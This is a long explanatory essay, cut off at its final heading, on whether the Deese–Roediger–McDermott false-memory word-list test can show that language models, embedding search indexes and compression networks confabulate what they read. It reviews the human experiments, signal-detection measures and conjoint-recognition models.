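# Can the Roediger–McDermott word-list test show whether AI systems confabulate what they read or said?

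## The word-list experiment and the three places a language model can keep information

The Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure, or DRM test, is a psychology experiment in which people remember a word that nobody presented to them. An experimenter reads out a list of words related to sleep, such as bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, but leaves out the word "sleep" itself. When the listeners write down what they heard, many of them include "sleep", and many of those say they remember hearing it. Psychologists call the missing word the critical lure.

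Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look much the same from outside. A model can attribute to a book a line that is not in it, or describe a step in its own earlier work that it never took. Such errors can be called confabulation, meaning a false report given as true without intent to deceive. Neurologists, philosophers and computer scientists each also use the word more narrowly. The DRM test is attractive here because the experimenter knows what was on the list, picks the likely wrong answer in advance, and can count how often it appears. The hard part of running the test on a language model is deciding what it would mean for the model to have studied a list.

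### From Deese's lists to the 1995 experiments

The test in its present form comes from *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995). The two psychologists, then at Rice University, revived a 1959 experiment by James Deese that almost nobody had followed up. They found only 14 citations of it since 1969.

Deese had wanted to predict which wrong words people include when they recall a list. For each of 36 words, he gathered the 12 words that people most often say it brings to mind. The list for "needle" had thread, pin, eye and sewing near the top, and haystack and injection further down. With some of these lists, people often recalled the missing word. Other lists did not have this effect, and nobody who heard the list for "butterfly" recalled "butterfly".

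To find out why, Deese had a separate group of people say what each list word, such as "sewing" or "thimble", brought to mind. The more often a list's words brought up the missing word in this group, the more often the first group had falsely recalled it. The correlation was .87, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. So the association that matters runs from the list words to the missing word. "Butterfly" brings its list words to mind, but they do not bring "butterfly" to mind, so the list fails to produce the false memory.

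Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, separated the two directions more deliberately. They built 28 six-word lists, each with three lures instead of one, varying the strength of the links from lure to list widely while keeping the links from list to lure about equal on average. Forty students studied 14 lists each. They wrongly recognised 20% of the lures with strong links to their lists and 19% of those with weak links, against 6% of comparable lures whose lists they had not studied. False recognition did rise with the strength of the links from list to lure. With whole lists as the unit of analysis, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the links from lure to list. An analysis of the 84 individual lures had a good chance of detecting such an effect but showed none.

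A list works well only if the test-taker associates its words with the lure. The standard lists are based on word associations that two researchers published in Minnesota in 1954. A given language model may not have the same associations, so researchers should check this before interpreting its score.

Roediger and McDermott also had a theoretical reason for their interest. Since the 1930s, psychologists had followed Frederic Bartlett in separating reproductive memory, which plays material back, from reconstructive memory, which fills in missing parts during remembering and often gets them wrong. They usually assumed that people tend to reconstruct stories and real events but recall word lists by rote. A large false-memory effect with plain word lists would challenge that assumption.

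Their first experiment tested 36 students in a university class on human memory, using six of the 12-word lists that had produced the most false recall for Deese. Roediger read each list aloud, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. The students then had 2.5 minutes to write down as many words as they could without any aid, a task called free recall. They were asked to be reasonably confident of each word and not to guess.

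The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Wild guessing cannot explain this, because all other wrong words combined appeared for only 14% of the lists. Students tended to write the lure late, on average about seventh in an answer of eight or nine words, and only 2% of these intrusions were in the first fifth of the answer.

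A few minutes after the last list, the students took a recognition test, in which they judged whether words had been on the lists. They saw 42 words, 12 old and 30 new, and rated each on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old". Calling a studied word old is a hit, and calling an unstudied word old is a false alarm. The hit rate was 86%. The false-alarm rate was 2% for words unrelated to any list and 21% for weakly related words, such as "couch" for the list about chairs. For the critical lures it was 84%, which did not differ significantly from the hit rate. The students were somewhat more confident about the studied words, rating 75% of them "sure old", compared with 58% of the lures.

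The experiment left other explanations open. The students had already recalled every list before the recognition test, so some may have recognised "sleep" because they had written it down themselves. Each lure also came after other words from or related to its list on the test sheet, which could have made students more likely to recognise it. Finally, words like "sleep" and "chair" may feel familiar whether or not someone has studied the related list.

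The second experiment dealt with most of this. Roediger and McDermott recorded 24 lists of 15 words on tape, and each of 30 students heard 16 of them. Students recalled eight of these lists and did arithmetic after the other eight, with a different signal after the list for each task. They did not hear the remaining eight lists. Roediger and McDermott rotated the lists across groups of students so that each list was used in every condition. The final recognition test mixed words from all 24 lists in random order.

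False recall rose to 55% of the lists. Students recalled studied words from the middle positions less often, at 47%, though the difference fell short of statistical significance. One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. She was also the only one who never recalled a lure, and the experimenters replaced her results with those of a new subject.

The recognition rates from the second experiment were as follows:

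| Share of words called "old" | List heard and recalled | List heard, then arithmetic | List not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list words | 79% | 65% | 11% |
| Critical lures | 81% | 72% | 16% |

The right-hand column shows that the familiarity of the lures explains little of the error. When students had not heard a list, they falsely recognized its lure somewhat more often than its ordinary words, but the gap is small compared with the rest of the table. The lure effect is the rate at which people call critical lures old, minus the rate for comparable words whose lists they did not study. It was 65 percentage points after recall and 56 without it, so recalling a list strengthened the error but was not necessary for it.

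For each word they called old, the students also had to say whether they remembered it or just knew it. Remembering a word meant having a vivid memory of its presentation, such as the speaker's voice, the neighbouring word, or what they were thinking at the time. Roediger and McDermott expected the lures to feel only familiar, since most false alarms in earlier experiments had been of that kind. But the students claimed to remember 72% of the lures they falsely recognised from lists they had recalled, the same figure as for the studied words they recognised from those lists. Without the recall round, the figures were 53% for lures and 63% for studied words. The students later recognised 93% of the lures they had written down during recall.

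Roediger and McDermott concluded that Bartlett's contrast was ill-founded and that "all remembering is constructive in nature". That is a broad conclusion to draw from lists selected because they cause errors, when other lists built the same way cause none. But the basic finding is among the most reliable in the psychology of memory. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews the later research. Four or five related words are enough to produce the illusion, which can last for weeks or months, and researchers have found it in languages including Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Warning people about the lure beforehand makes the error less common but does not eliminate it.

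### Measuring memory with d′

Rates of "old" answers have an obvious weakness. A person who calls every word old gets a perfect hit rate and has shown no memory at all. The same goes for a language model with a habit of answering yes. Researchers therefore often report a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares two rates after converting each to a normal score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

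The normal score z of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a score of 0, 84% has a score of about 1, and 16% about −1. Someone who says "old" at the same rate for studied and unstudied words gets a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

We can estimate d′ from the averages in the first experiment, although researchers normally calculate it for each person and then average the results. For studied words against unrelated words, the rates of 86% and 2% give 1.08 + 2.05, or about 3.1. For studied words against critical lures, 86% and 84% give 1.08 − 0.99, or about 0.1. The same students could tell studied words from unrelated words almost perfectly but could hardly tell them from critical lures.

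The formula can also measure how much hearing a list increases false recognition of its lure. In this case, the hit rate is the rate for lures whose lists the students heard, and the false-alarm rate is the rate for lures whose lists they did not hear. In the second experiment, without the recall round, the result is about 1.6 for both the lures and the words that were on the lists. By this measure, hearing a list increased recognition of its lure about as much as recognition of the words on it.

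Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite z-score, so researchers adjust them slightly towards 50% before calculating d′. When respondents make almost no mistakes, d′ therefore depends partly on the size of the adjustment.

### Why people report the missing word

In the 1960s, Benton Underwood proposed that a person who hears "hot" may think of "cold" and later mistake that thought for a word on the list. Roediger and McDermott looked first to this idea, which grew into activation-monitoring theory. *How gist and association affect false memory* describes the theory's steps.

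We can picture each word a person knows as a node in a network. The more readily one word evokes another, the shorter the distance between their nodes. Hearing "bed" activates its node, and some of that activation spreads to nearby nodes, including the one for "sleep". "Rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream" then each add a little more. Any one contribution might be too weak to matter, but by the end of the list "sleep" has received activation from most of the words on it and may be about as active as if the speaker had said it. The listener may or may not have consciously thought of the word while hearing the list.

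The second half of the theory concerns the test. "Sleep" now comes to mind easily, and the person has to work out whether it was on the tape or the other words suggested it. Psychologists call this source monitoring. People do it by looking for details they would remember only if they had heard the word, such as the sound of the voice, and rejecting words that lack them. When this check fails, the person attributes "sleep" to the tape and falsely remembers hearing it.

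Deese's correlation is the best single piece of evidence for the activation half, since it shows that the error becomes more common as the links from list to lure get stronger. The number of related words also matters. In an experiment by Douglas Hintzman that Roediger and McDermott cite, false recognition of words from a category rose from about 8% when the list contained no other members of the category to around 35% when it contained five. As evidence for the monitoring half, Coane and colleagues cite findings that warnings reduce errors, that people with more working memory make fewer of them, and that younger adults make fewer than older ones.

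Activation alone should make the lure feel familiar, but it does not explain why people claim to remember it so vividly. Roediger and McDermott favoured the suggestion that people treat the ease with which a word comes to mind as evidence that they heard it. If "sleep" comes to mind easily, and they can easily imagine how the speaker would have said it, they mistake the imagined voice for a remembered one. This would also explain why writing the lure down strengthens the false memory, because a word comes to mind more easily once a person has already produced it. The explanation is plausible, but the 1995 experiments did not test it directly.

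The main alternative, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people form two memories in parallel, a verbatim trace of the exact item and a gist trace of its meaning or theme. People accept "sleep" because it fits the gist of the list, and they can reject it if they still have good verbatim traces to compare it with.

### What "studied" could mean for a language model

The word "studied" had a clear meaning for the students at Rice. They listened to a tape, and whatever they reported afterwards had to come from memory. A language model has no single counterpart to this, because its answer can draw on its weights, its context window, or notes kept outside both.

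The weights are the numbers set by training, usually many billions of them. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to calculate which token is likely to come next. Training consists mostly of running through enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After training, the model keeps only the combined effect of these adjustments on its weights, not the text itself. It has no separate copy of most documents, though it can reproduce some passages word for word, typically ones that occurred many times in the training text.

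*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel between this kind of training and an established theory that human memory is adapted to predicting what information a person will need in a given situation. The parallel is more a reason to run the experiment than to expect a particular result, because two systems can both be shaped by prediction and still make quite different errors.

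For the weights, "studied" would have to mean that the list was in the training text, so the experimenter loses the control that made the original test so clean. Any large body of English text contains the word "sleep" a huge number of times. The experimenter therefore has to ask about a particular document, such as whether a certain chapter contained a certain word, or else train the model further on new lists and test it on those. The standard lists are also a problem. Roediger and McDermott printed all 24 of them in an appendix, and Coane and colleagues report that other publications had cited the paper over 2,450 times by January 2021. A model that answers "sleep" to "bed, rest, awake" may just have learned the answer from the literature. It resembles the student who saw through the experiment, except that no one can replace it with a model that was never trained on text about the test.

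The context window is the text a language model can consult directly while it answers. It holds the user's question, any documents the user supplied, and the conversation so far, up to a maximum number of tokens. The model can use this text without any change to its weights. If "bed" is in the window, the exact word is available at every step of the calculation.

A model studies a list, in this sense, by having it in the prompt. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) put the instructions and 12 lists in the opening message, then used 168 more messages to ask whether particular words had been in that first message. A student in the same position would have the lists on the desk during the exam. Roediger and McDermott prevented this. In their second experiment, students turned each answer sheet over after the recall period so that they couldn't see even the words they had written. Still, a model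 may not make good use of the text in its window. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns in its *Compaction overview* for programmers that the quality of responses declines as a conversation grows.

*Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes how long conversations, and long tasks with heavy use of software tools, can exceed the context window's limit. One remedy is for the model to write notes to a file or database that persists after the conversation ends. The software then loads the relevant notes into the window when needed. If the notes contain the list word for word, loading them puts the list back in the window. If they contain only "a list of words about sleep", the model no longer has the individual words and has to work from the theme.

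How the software finds the right note matters too. Many such systems search by meaning, using a separate model that converts each piece of text into a long row of numbers, with similar rows for texts with related meanings. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) ran the DRM lists through a model of this type. In this test, a list counted as studied once the model had converted its words into numbers, and a test word counted as "old" if its row was similar enough to the stored ones. No language model gave an answer, so the results describe the search index and don't by themselves show what a chatbot will report.

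Compaction, the other remedy for a full window, replaces an earlier stretch of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue in the limited space. In Anthropic's version, Claude writes the summary. Describing its own product, Anthropic calls the result "high-fidelity" and says that performance suffers only minimally. The company also offers a narrower tool that deletes old results from software tools when the model can fetch them again, but keeps a record that the model once fetched them. That record shows that something was removed, whereas a summary reads smoothly even if something is missing from it.

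With compaction, "studied" means that the list was once in the context window but only a summary of it remains. This arrangement is the most like the 1995 experiment, because the respondent had full access to the words, lost it, and must answer from what remains. It also separates two steps that are hard to tell apart in people. The lure can enter when the model writes the summary, or later, when the model reads a vague summary and fills in what was probably there. If the summary is readable, an experimenter can check which happened. OpenAI's compaction format prevents this check, because the item that carries the conversation forward is encrypted and not meant for people to read.

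The question is whether a lure effect in a language model would show that the model reconstructs what it read or said by association instead of retrieving it. *The Geometry of Forgetting* represents the case for applying the test to AI systems. On this view, a system that organises what it stores by meaning will tend to mistake something close in meaning for something it stored, much as people do. The conceptual-storage objection is that a system that stores concepts and not words has retrieved correctly when it reports "sleep". A third view is that a model with the text in its context has nothing to reconstruct. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* supports this view for the larger models it tested.

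## The case for the test: systems that store by meaning confuse related things

The main reason to expect lure effects in artificial systems predates today's chatbots by more than two decades. The 1995 paper credits it to James McClelland, a psychologist who helped develop neural-network models of the mind. In these models, perceiving an event activates some units in a large set of simple, densely connected ones, and remembering the event reactivates them. But activity can come from several sources, and the network may be unable to distinguish them. If hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" produces the same activity as hearing "sleep", nothing in that activity indicates whether "sleep" was on the list.

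In *Memory as a Constructive Process*, McClelland explains that the overlap arises because similar things share units. The patterns for a cheetah and a leopard have far more in common than either has with the pattern for a flamingo. Each experience slightly changes the strength of many connections, and other experiences change the same connections, so the network has no separate record of any one experience to retrieve. On this theory, even remembering what a dog looks like draws on many past experiences at once.

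This argument doesn't depend on brains. Training a language model also adjusts one shared set of weights, text after text, so people who expect the DRM test to transfer can apply McClelland's reasoning almost unchanged. But the argument holds only if the list words produce nearly the same activity as the lure and the system has nothing else to check against. In McClelland's own theory, people also have a second system that learns new events quickly. The patient known as HM, who lost the brain region responsible for it, kept his vocabulary and general knowledge but could not remember a visitor who had left the room minutes before.

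### Measuring similarity with embeddings

Search by meaning uses rows of numbers called embeddings, which can also be used to measure how close a lure is to its list. *Hands-on false memories* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) describes a kind of embedding produced by training a small neural network on a large collection of text to predict each word from the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

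The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows, if we think of each row as an arrow in space:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two rows. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in that arrow's row. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

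Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The system stores "bed" as (2, 1, 2), "tired" as (1, 2, 2) and "dream" as (2, 2, 1). Each of these arrows has length 3. For "bed" and "tired", the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. The lure "sleep" is (1, 1, 1), which points in the same direction as the average of the three stored arrows. The unrelated word "copper" is (2, −2, 1).

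| Test word | Cosine with "bed" | With "tired" | With "dream" | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| tired | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| dream | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| sleep | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| copper | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The last two columns show two ways of deciding whether a word was on the list. The first system uses the word's highest score against any stored word. It can get every answer right by accepting only scores above 0.98, because a studied word always matches itself perfectly. The second uses the word's average score across the whole list. "Sleep" has a higher average than every word on the list, so any threshold that accepts "bed" also accepts "sleep". Both systems use the same embeddings, but only the second has McClelland's problem.

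### The word lists in a search index

*The Geometry of Forgetting* used all 24 lists from 1995 and BGE-large, an embedding model that represents each text as 1,024 numbers. Its developers built it for searching text, and the experimenters did not adjust it to imitate human memory. They set the threshold for "old" at a similarity of 0.82, which 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%) reached and no unrelated word did.

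The researchers, at the company Sentra and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, see such confusions as a side effect of a useful ability. A search by meaning can find a note about insomnia when someone asks about sleep, because the two are stored close together. A companion paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compared this index with other designs. A memory that linked items in a graph, using a different embedding model, accepted 5 of the 24 lures (0.208). Keyword search accepted none, but its results agreed with those of similarity search on only 15.5% of queries.

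They also doubt that longer embeddings would help. In the first paper, three models that represent each text with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers all had an effective dimension of about 16, meaning that the texts differed mostly along about 16 directions. But this figure depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. The companion paper lists estimates from about 11 to about 158 for one model.

The main comparison with people in *The Geometry of Forgetting* is weaker than it looks because the two rates come from different tasks. The index's rate of 0.583 is from a recognition task, while the human rate of about 0.55 is how often students wrote down the lure in free recall. In recognition, the students accepted between 72% and 84% of the lures. The lure effect, which subtracts a baseline rate, gives a closer match, at 58 points for the index and 56 for students who had not recalled the list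 first. But the index's baseline is its zero rate for unrelated words, whereas the students' baseline is their 16% rate for lures whose lists they never heard.

Either match depends on where the experimenters put the threshold. They chose 0.82 because no unrelated word passed it, but any higher threshold would meet that condition too. They call the choice "an operating convention" themselves. The average similarities they print for four of the lists show how much depends on it:

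| List | Studied words | Lure | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.672 |
| Needle | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.699 |
| Rough | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.693 |
| Sweet | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.700 |

The studied words match their own stored embeddings exactly, as in the "highest" column of the invented example. Raising the threshold to 0.84 would reject all four lures and keep every studied word. The two groups can therefore be separated perfectly by score, although the paper describes lures as "geometrically indistinguishable" from studied items. By contrast, without the recall round, the students accepted 72% of the lures and only 65% of the studied words, so being stricter would have made them reject more studied words too.

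The companion paper reports the same rate of 0.583 for the same embedding model at a threshold of 0.864, which is puzzling because all four of these lures would fail that threshold.

Barman and colleagues also offer a proof that adjusting the threshold cannot remove the error. Suppose a system scores each word by how far it points in one fixed direction, and accepts scores of at least τ. Suppose every studied word scores at least τ + m, and the lure lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so the lure must score at least τ + m − δ. If δ is smaller than m, the system accepts the lure. If δ is zero, no threshold can accept all the studied words and reject the lure.

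The proof applies to a system that scores words by their average similarity to the list, but not to one that scores them by their similarity to the closest stored word, because that score does not come from a single fixed direction. The group's index appears to be of the second kind. The group reports that δ is smaller than m for all 24 lures, so the index would have accepted all of them if the proof applied to it, but it accepted only 14.

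The trade-off they describe still seems real for everyday searches. A person who asks "did she have trouble sleeping?" may need a note that reads "she lay awake until four". The threshold has to be loose enough to let such paraphrases through, so it will also let through some related but wrong notes. The word-list experiment does not measure this problem, because every studied word is tested in exactly the form the system stored. BGE-large is a model for sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that one suited to single words might give different rates. They also expect that labels recording where an item came from, or a separate check, could reduce the errors.

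### Predicting which words fool people

A matching average is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if similarity in text predicted which particular words people falsely recognise, and psychologists have been testing this.

Gatti and colleagues had 71 Italian students study 12 lists. For each new word on the test, they calculated its average cosine with the 12 words on the relevant list, giving more weight to more common list words. They used a text-based measure because the standard lists are built from word associations. Explaining false memories with those same associations risks circularity, since the associations and the false memories may come from the same mental processes. Earlier work found a correlation of about .50 between the text-based measure and the strength of people's associations from list to lure, so the two measures overlap only partly.

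Petilli, Rodio and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation*, used two measures of similarity, one from 639 billion words of text and one from about 15 million images. Both helped predict people's false memories, whether people studied words or pictures. The text measure mattered more for words, and the image measure mattered more for pictures. Text statistics therefore capture part of what misleads people, but a system trained on text alone lacks the part that images capture.

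The closest of these models to McClelland's argument is that of Ham and Jenkins (2023), in *A Computational Model of Lexical False Memory*. In their model, each studied word spreads some activation to the words around it, and the contributions add up:

f(x) = Σ exp(−p × dᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the test word x and the i-th studied word, and p is a precision setting. The model then adds random noise and classifies the word as old if the result passes a threshold. A high p keeps activation close to the studied words, which score higher than the lure. When p is low, activation spreads further, so the lure receives some from every studied word and can score higher than any of them.

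Ham and Jenkins fitted the model to the answers of 107 people who each studied 12 lists of ten words. It reproduced the general pattern but predicted too few errors on lures and too many on other new words. They suspect the fitting procedure caused the mismatch, since the model can produce a large effect with other settings. This limits what anyone can conclude from word embeddings alone, because the same distances between words can produce a strong illusion or almost none, depending on how precisely the system remembers.

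A search index could also be compared with people list by list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to cause the error and found large differences in how often they did. The four lures in the table above all score within 0.016 of one another. Four lists are too few to settle the matter, but matching people's error rates on individual lists would be a much harder test than matching one average.

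Another problem is that cosine similarity ignores the direction of an association. The cosine of "butterfly" with a list word is the same whichever comes first. Human associations can be stronger in one direction than the other, which is why Deese's "butterfly" list failed to produce false recall. If a search index accepted "butterfly" as readily as "sleep", it would be making a different error from the one people make. Running the "butterfly" list through the same index would be an easy way to check.

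### Networks that rebuild a list from a compressed code

A search index keeps an embedding for each item, but McClelland had in mind a system that keeps no such record and has to rebuild the event. Two groups have run the DRM lists on networks of roughly this kind. Both wanted to explain human memory, so they chose their designs with such errors in mind, but they did not train the networks to produce lures.

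Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, trained a network on excerpts from Wikipedia, each cut to 40 words. One half of the network squeezes the words of an excerpt into a code of 100 numbers, ignoring their order. The other half tries to rebuild the words from the code. Training minimises

D + βR

where D is the error in the rebuilt text, R is the amount of information that the code keeps, and β sets the price of keeping it. A higher β forces the network to compress more. It then does best by keeping the topic of the text and filling in words that usually go with that topic.

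The researchers gave the trained network ten of the 1995 lists, leaving out those whose words were too rare in the training text. Like people's answers, the rebuilt lists contained the lure about as often as the words from the original lists. But the researchers had chosen β to produce that match, so it is not evidence that the network would make this error at a human rate without tuning.

Varying β gave a more informative result. With little compression, the network recalled the studied words well and almost never produced the lure. As compression increased, it recalled fewer studied words and produced the lure more often. With extreme compression, the lure disappeared too, because the code no longer held even the topic. People show something similar over time. In experiments that Nagy and colleagues cite, recall of studied words fell sharply over three weeks while recall of lures largely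 persisted, but after two months the lures were mostly forgotten too.

So a network can organise everything by meaning and still make almost no such errors if it keeps enough detail. The compressed code that produced the errors also let the network recall lists of related words better than lists of random ones. The errors also depended on the text the network was trained on. In Wikipedia, "chair" is strongly associated with "organization", an association that plays no part in the DRM list about chairs. Only 25% of the words in the lists used were among the 50 words that the network associated most closely with the lure.

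Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, added a way to pick out a particular list. They trained a similar network on simple stories, then stored each of 20 DRM lists as a compressed code with a unique tag for the time and place of hearing it. To test recall, they presented a list's tag. The memory returned the matching code, and the network turned it back into words. Words that scored above 0.5 counted as recalled.

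The network often recalled the lure. It also forgot some studied words and added other unstudied ones, such as "vet" for the list about doctors. When the researchers stored random parts of each list, recall of the lure rose with the number of words stored, as it does in people. The system could find the right memory and still report a wrong word, because the same code that generates "nurse" and "hospital" also tends to generate "doctor". A stricter threshold would not easily fix this, because the network has no exact copy of the studied words to compare with its output, and the threshold would also exclude studied words that were weakly recalled.

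### From finding text to writing it

An embedding index returns stored items or similarity scores. A language model writes new text, and it may or may not have the original words available. A lure that passes the index's threshold is only a possible cause of a wrong answer, because the index may also return the exact text of the note, which the model can then read. Barman and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's geometry from its behaviour. They report that lures lie among the studied words in a language model's internal activity, yet the model rejected every lure when it had the list to check.

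The compressing networks come closer to the case of a language model working without the text, but they ignored word order, so they could not write a sentence. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, replaced them with the language model Mistral 7B and used 500 very short stories instead of word lists. A separate embedding model turned each story into a single vector that captured its gist, which the language model could read in place of one token. They also stored a few of the most surprising phrases word for word, then asked the language model to write out the story from the vector and these phrases.

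Stories rebuilt from the gist alone kept the general outline but included plausible, invented details. In one original story, Jane oversleeps on her first day in a new job and arrives an hour late. In the rebuilt version, she also misses her alarm, has trouble finding the office and gets lost. The rebuilt story about a girl's trip to an aquarium added that her favourite part was the shark tank. Keeping more of the original text made the rebuilt stories more accurate but took up more space.

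These additions resemble lures, but Spens and Burgess did not choose the likely wrong details in advance or measure how often the model would produce them for a story it had never seen. "Got lost" may be what Mistral tends to write about anyone's first day at work. A DRM test needs that comparison to separate errors caused by the stored gist from what the model ordinarily writes.

In another experiment, they trained the model on a story so that it was stored in the weights. They first trained copies of the model on Wikipedia articles, each copy on one of five subjects such as sport or health, and then trained each copy on the story that Bartlett had used in the 1930s. Given the story's first few words, the copies continued it with details that leaned towards the subject of their earlier training. This is good evidence that earlier training can influence what a language model reproduces from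 its weights. But the model's word choices were partly random, so a new word in a retelling was not necessarily the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

The result also fits McClelland's view that experiences overlap in shared connections. But his claim that such a system cannot retrieve a specific memory is too strong for language models, which can reproduce some passages exactly despite their shared weights. An experiment is therefore needed to establish whether a model has to rebuild a particular passage from the gist.

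## The objection that a system which stores concepts has nothing to misremember

Even if an experiment showed that a model had kept only the gist of a word list, the experimenters would still have to answer the conceptual-storage objection. That name is only a descriptive label, and the objection has two forms.

The theme-only form is about what remains of one particular list:

1. After studying the list, the system keeps its theme but not its individual words.
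2. Retrieval fails only when a report departs from what the system kept.
3. "Sleep" fits the theme at least as well as any word on the list.
4. So a system that reports "sleep" has retrieved correctly, and the fault lies in asking it for words it never kept.

The shared-weights form is about how a neural network learns:

1. Learning a text only adjusts weights that many other texts also adjust.
2. A system that learns this way has no separate record of any one item.
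3. A report can match or miss a record only if the record exists.
4. So reporting "sleep" cannot be a failed retrieval, because there was nothing to retrieve.

The first two premises of the shared-weights form of the objection come from McClelland's theory of memory, but he used them to explain why people misremember.

If either form of the objection is right, a lure effect is evidence only of what a system stores, not of how it retrieves it, so the DRM test could not show that a model reconstructs what it read or said.

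### What makes a false memory false

The obvious reply is that psychologists judge a memory against the event, not against what the person stored. Roediger and McDermott define false memories as "remembering events that never happened", or remembering events very differently from how they happened. "Sleep" was not on the tape, so a memory of hearing it is false.

That settles the terminology but doesn't identify the mechanism. One system might store only the note "words about sleep" and accept any test word that fits. Another might store all 15 words but accept any test word that resembles the list as a whole. Both would accept "sleep" and get the same score, but only the second would have the information needed to answer correctly.

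A better reply is that a stored theme shows only that the list had words related to sleep, not that "sleep" itself was on it. Abadie and Rousselle (2023), in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, describe how people typically feel when they retrieve only the gist of a list about music. They know they heard words related to music but can't remember which ones. A system that reported only this much would be reading its store correctly. A system that claimed to remember the word "music" would be adding to what it had stored, even if it retrieved the theme correctly. Whether to call the addition misremembering or confabulation is a separate question.

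The objection is strongest when the test allows only "yes" or "no", because a respondent who knows only the theme has no accurate answer to give.

We also have good reason to doubt that people keep only the theme. Roediger and McDermott's lists began with the strongest associates of the missing word. In their first experiment, the chair list ended with "stool", while "couch", a slightly weaker associate, was left for the recognition test. Someone working from the theme alone would write down the two words about equally often. But the students recalled the last few words of a list especially well and rarely wrote down unstudied words other than the missing one, so they must have kept some of the actual words. They could still have relied on the theme once those ran out.

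### Separating the words from the theme

Fuzzy-trace theory generalizes this observation to the claim that people keep both verbatim traces of the words and gist traces of their meaning. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, add that verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces, so the same person might reject "sleep" today and accept it next month.

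If this is right, accepting "sleep" does not show that the listener has lost the words. Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999), in *Conjoint Recognition*, proposed a way to find out what the person still has, which is to change the question. Three groups study the same lists and see the same test words, but they have different instructions:

- **Studied only:** accept words that were on the lists.
- **Related only:** accept new words that are related to the lists.
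- **Either:** accept both.

In the model from Stahl and Klauer's *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm* (2008), a person who sees "sleep" remembers the exact words of the list with probability V. They then know that "sleep" was not one of them, so they answer "no" under the studied-only instruction and "yes" under the other two. If they don't remember the exact words, they remember the gist with probability G, in which case they answer "yes" under all three instructions. If they remember neither, they guess "yes" with probability b.

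The chance of a "yes" without exact memory is therefore

Y = (1 − V) × [G + (1 − G) × b]

and the model predicts these acceptance rates:

| Instruction | Studied word | Critical lure | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied only | V + Y | Y | b |
| Related only | Y | V + Y | b |
| Either | V + Y | V + Y | b |

V and G can have different values for studied words and for lures, and b can differ between instructions.

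In an invented example, people accept 20% of unrelated words under every instruction, so b is 0.20. They accept 45% of lures under the studied-only instruction and 70% under each of the others, so V = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. Dividing Y, which is 0.45, by 1 − V gives 0.60, which must equal G + (1 − G) × 0.20. Solving for G gives 0.50. So people recalled the exact words for a quarter of the lures, and only the gist for half of the rest.

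A system that kept only the theme would have a V of 0. Like the people in the example, it could accept 45% of lures under the studied-only instruction, but it would also accept 45% under the other two. An ordinary DRM test uses only the studied-only instruction, so both would get the same score.

### Vivid memories of the lure

With DRM lists, a strong gist trace can produce a vivid memory of the lure itself, which psychologists call phantom recollection. The 1999 model left this out. A person who "remembers" hearing "sleep" will accept it under the studied-only instruction and reject it under the related-only instruction, because it does not seem new.

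Liu and Brainerd's version of the model includes this possibility. Let P be the probability of phantom recollection when the exact words do not come back. If guessing rates are equal, the related-only rate for lures now exceeds the studied-only rate by V − (1 − V) × P. This difference is zero when V is 1/4 and P is 1/3, so a person with some exact memory would look just like a theme-only system.

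The "either" instruction solves the problem. If guessing rates are equal, the acceptance rate for lures under this instruction is higher than the studied-only rate by V, and higher than the related-only rate by (1 − V) × P. Using this method on a language model therefore requires asking all three questions.

Phantom recollection is common in people. Abadie and Rousselle cite an earlier conjoint-recognition experiment in which it accounted for 75% of the false recognition of critical lures, and vague gist memory accounted for 24%. In their own experiment, children aged 8 to 10 and young adults studied lists of eight related words and took a test a few seconds later. The children falsely recognised 42% of related new words and the adults 47%, but phantom recollection accounted for only 16% of the children's errors and about half of the adults'. Two groups can therefore make errors at similar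 rates for different reasons, which makes it hard to infer a mechanism from a lure rate.

### Saying yes to contradictory questions

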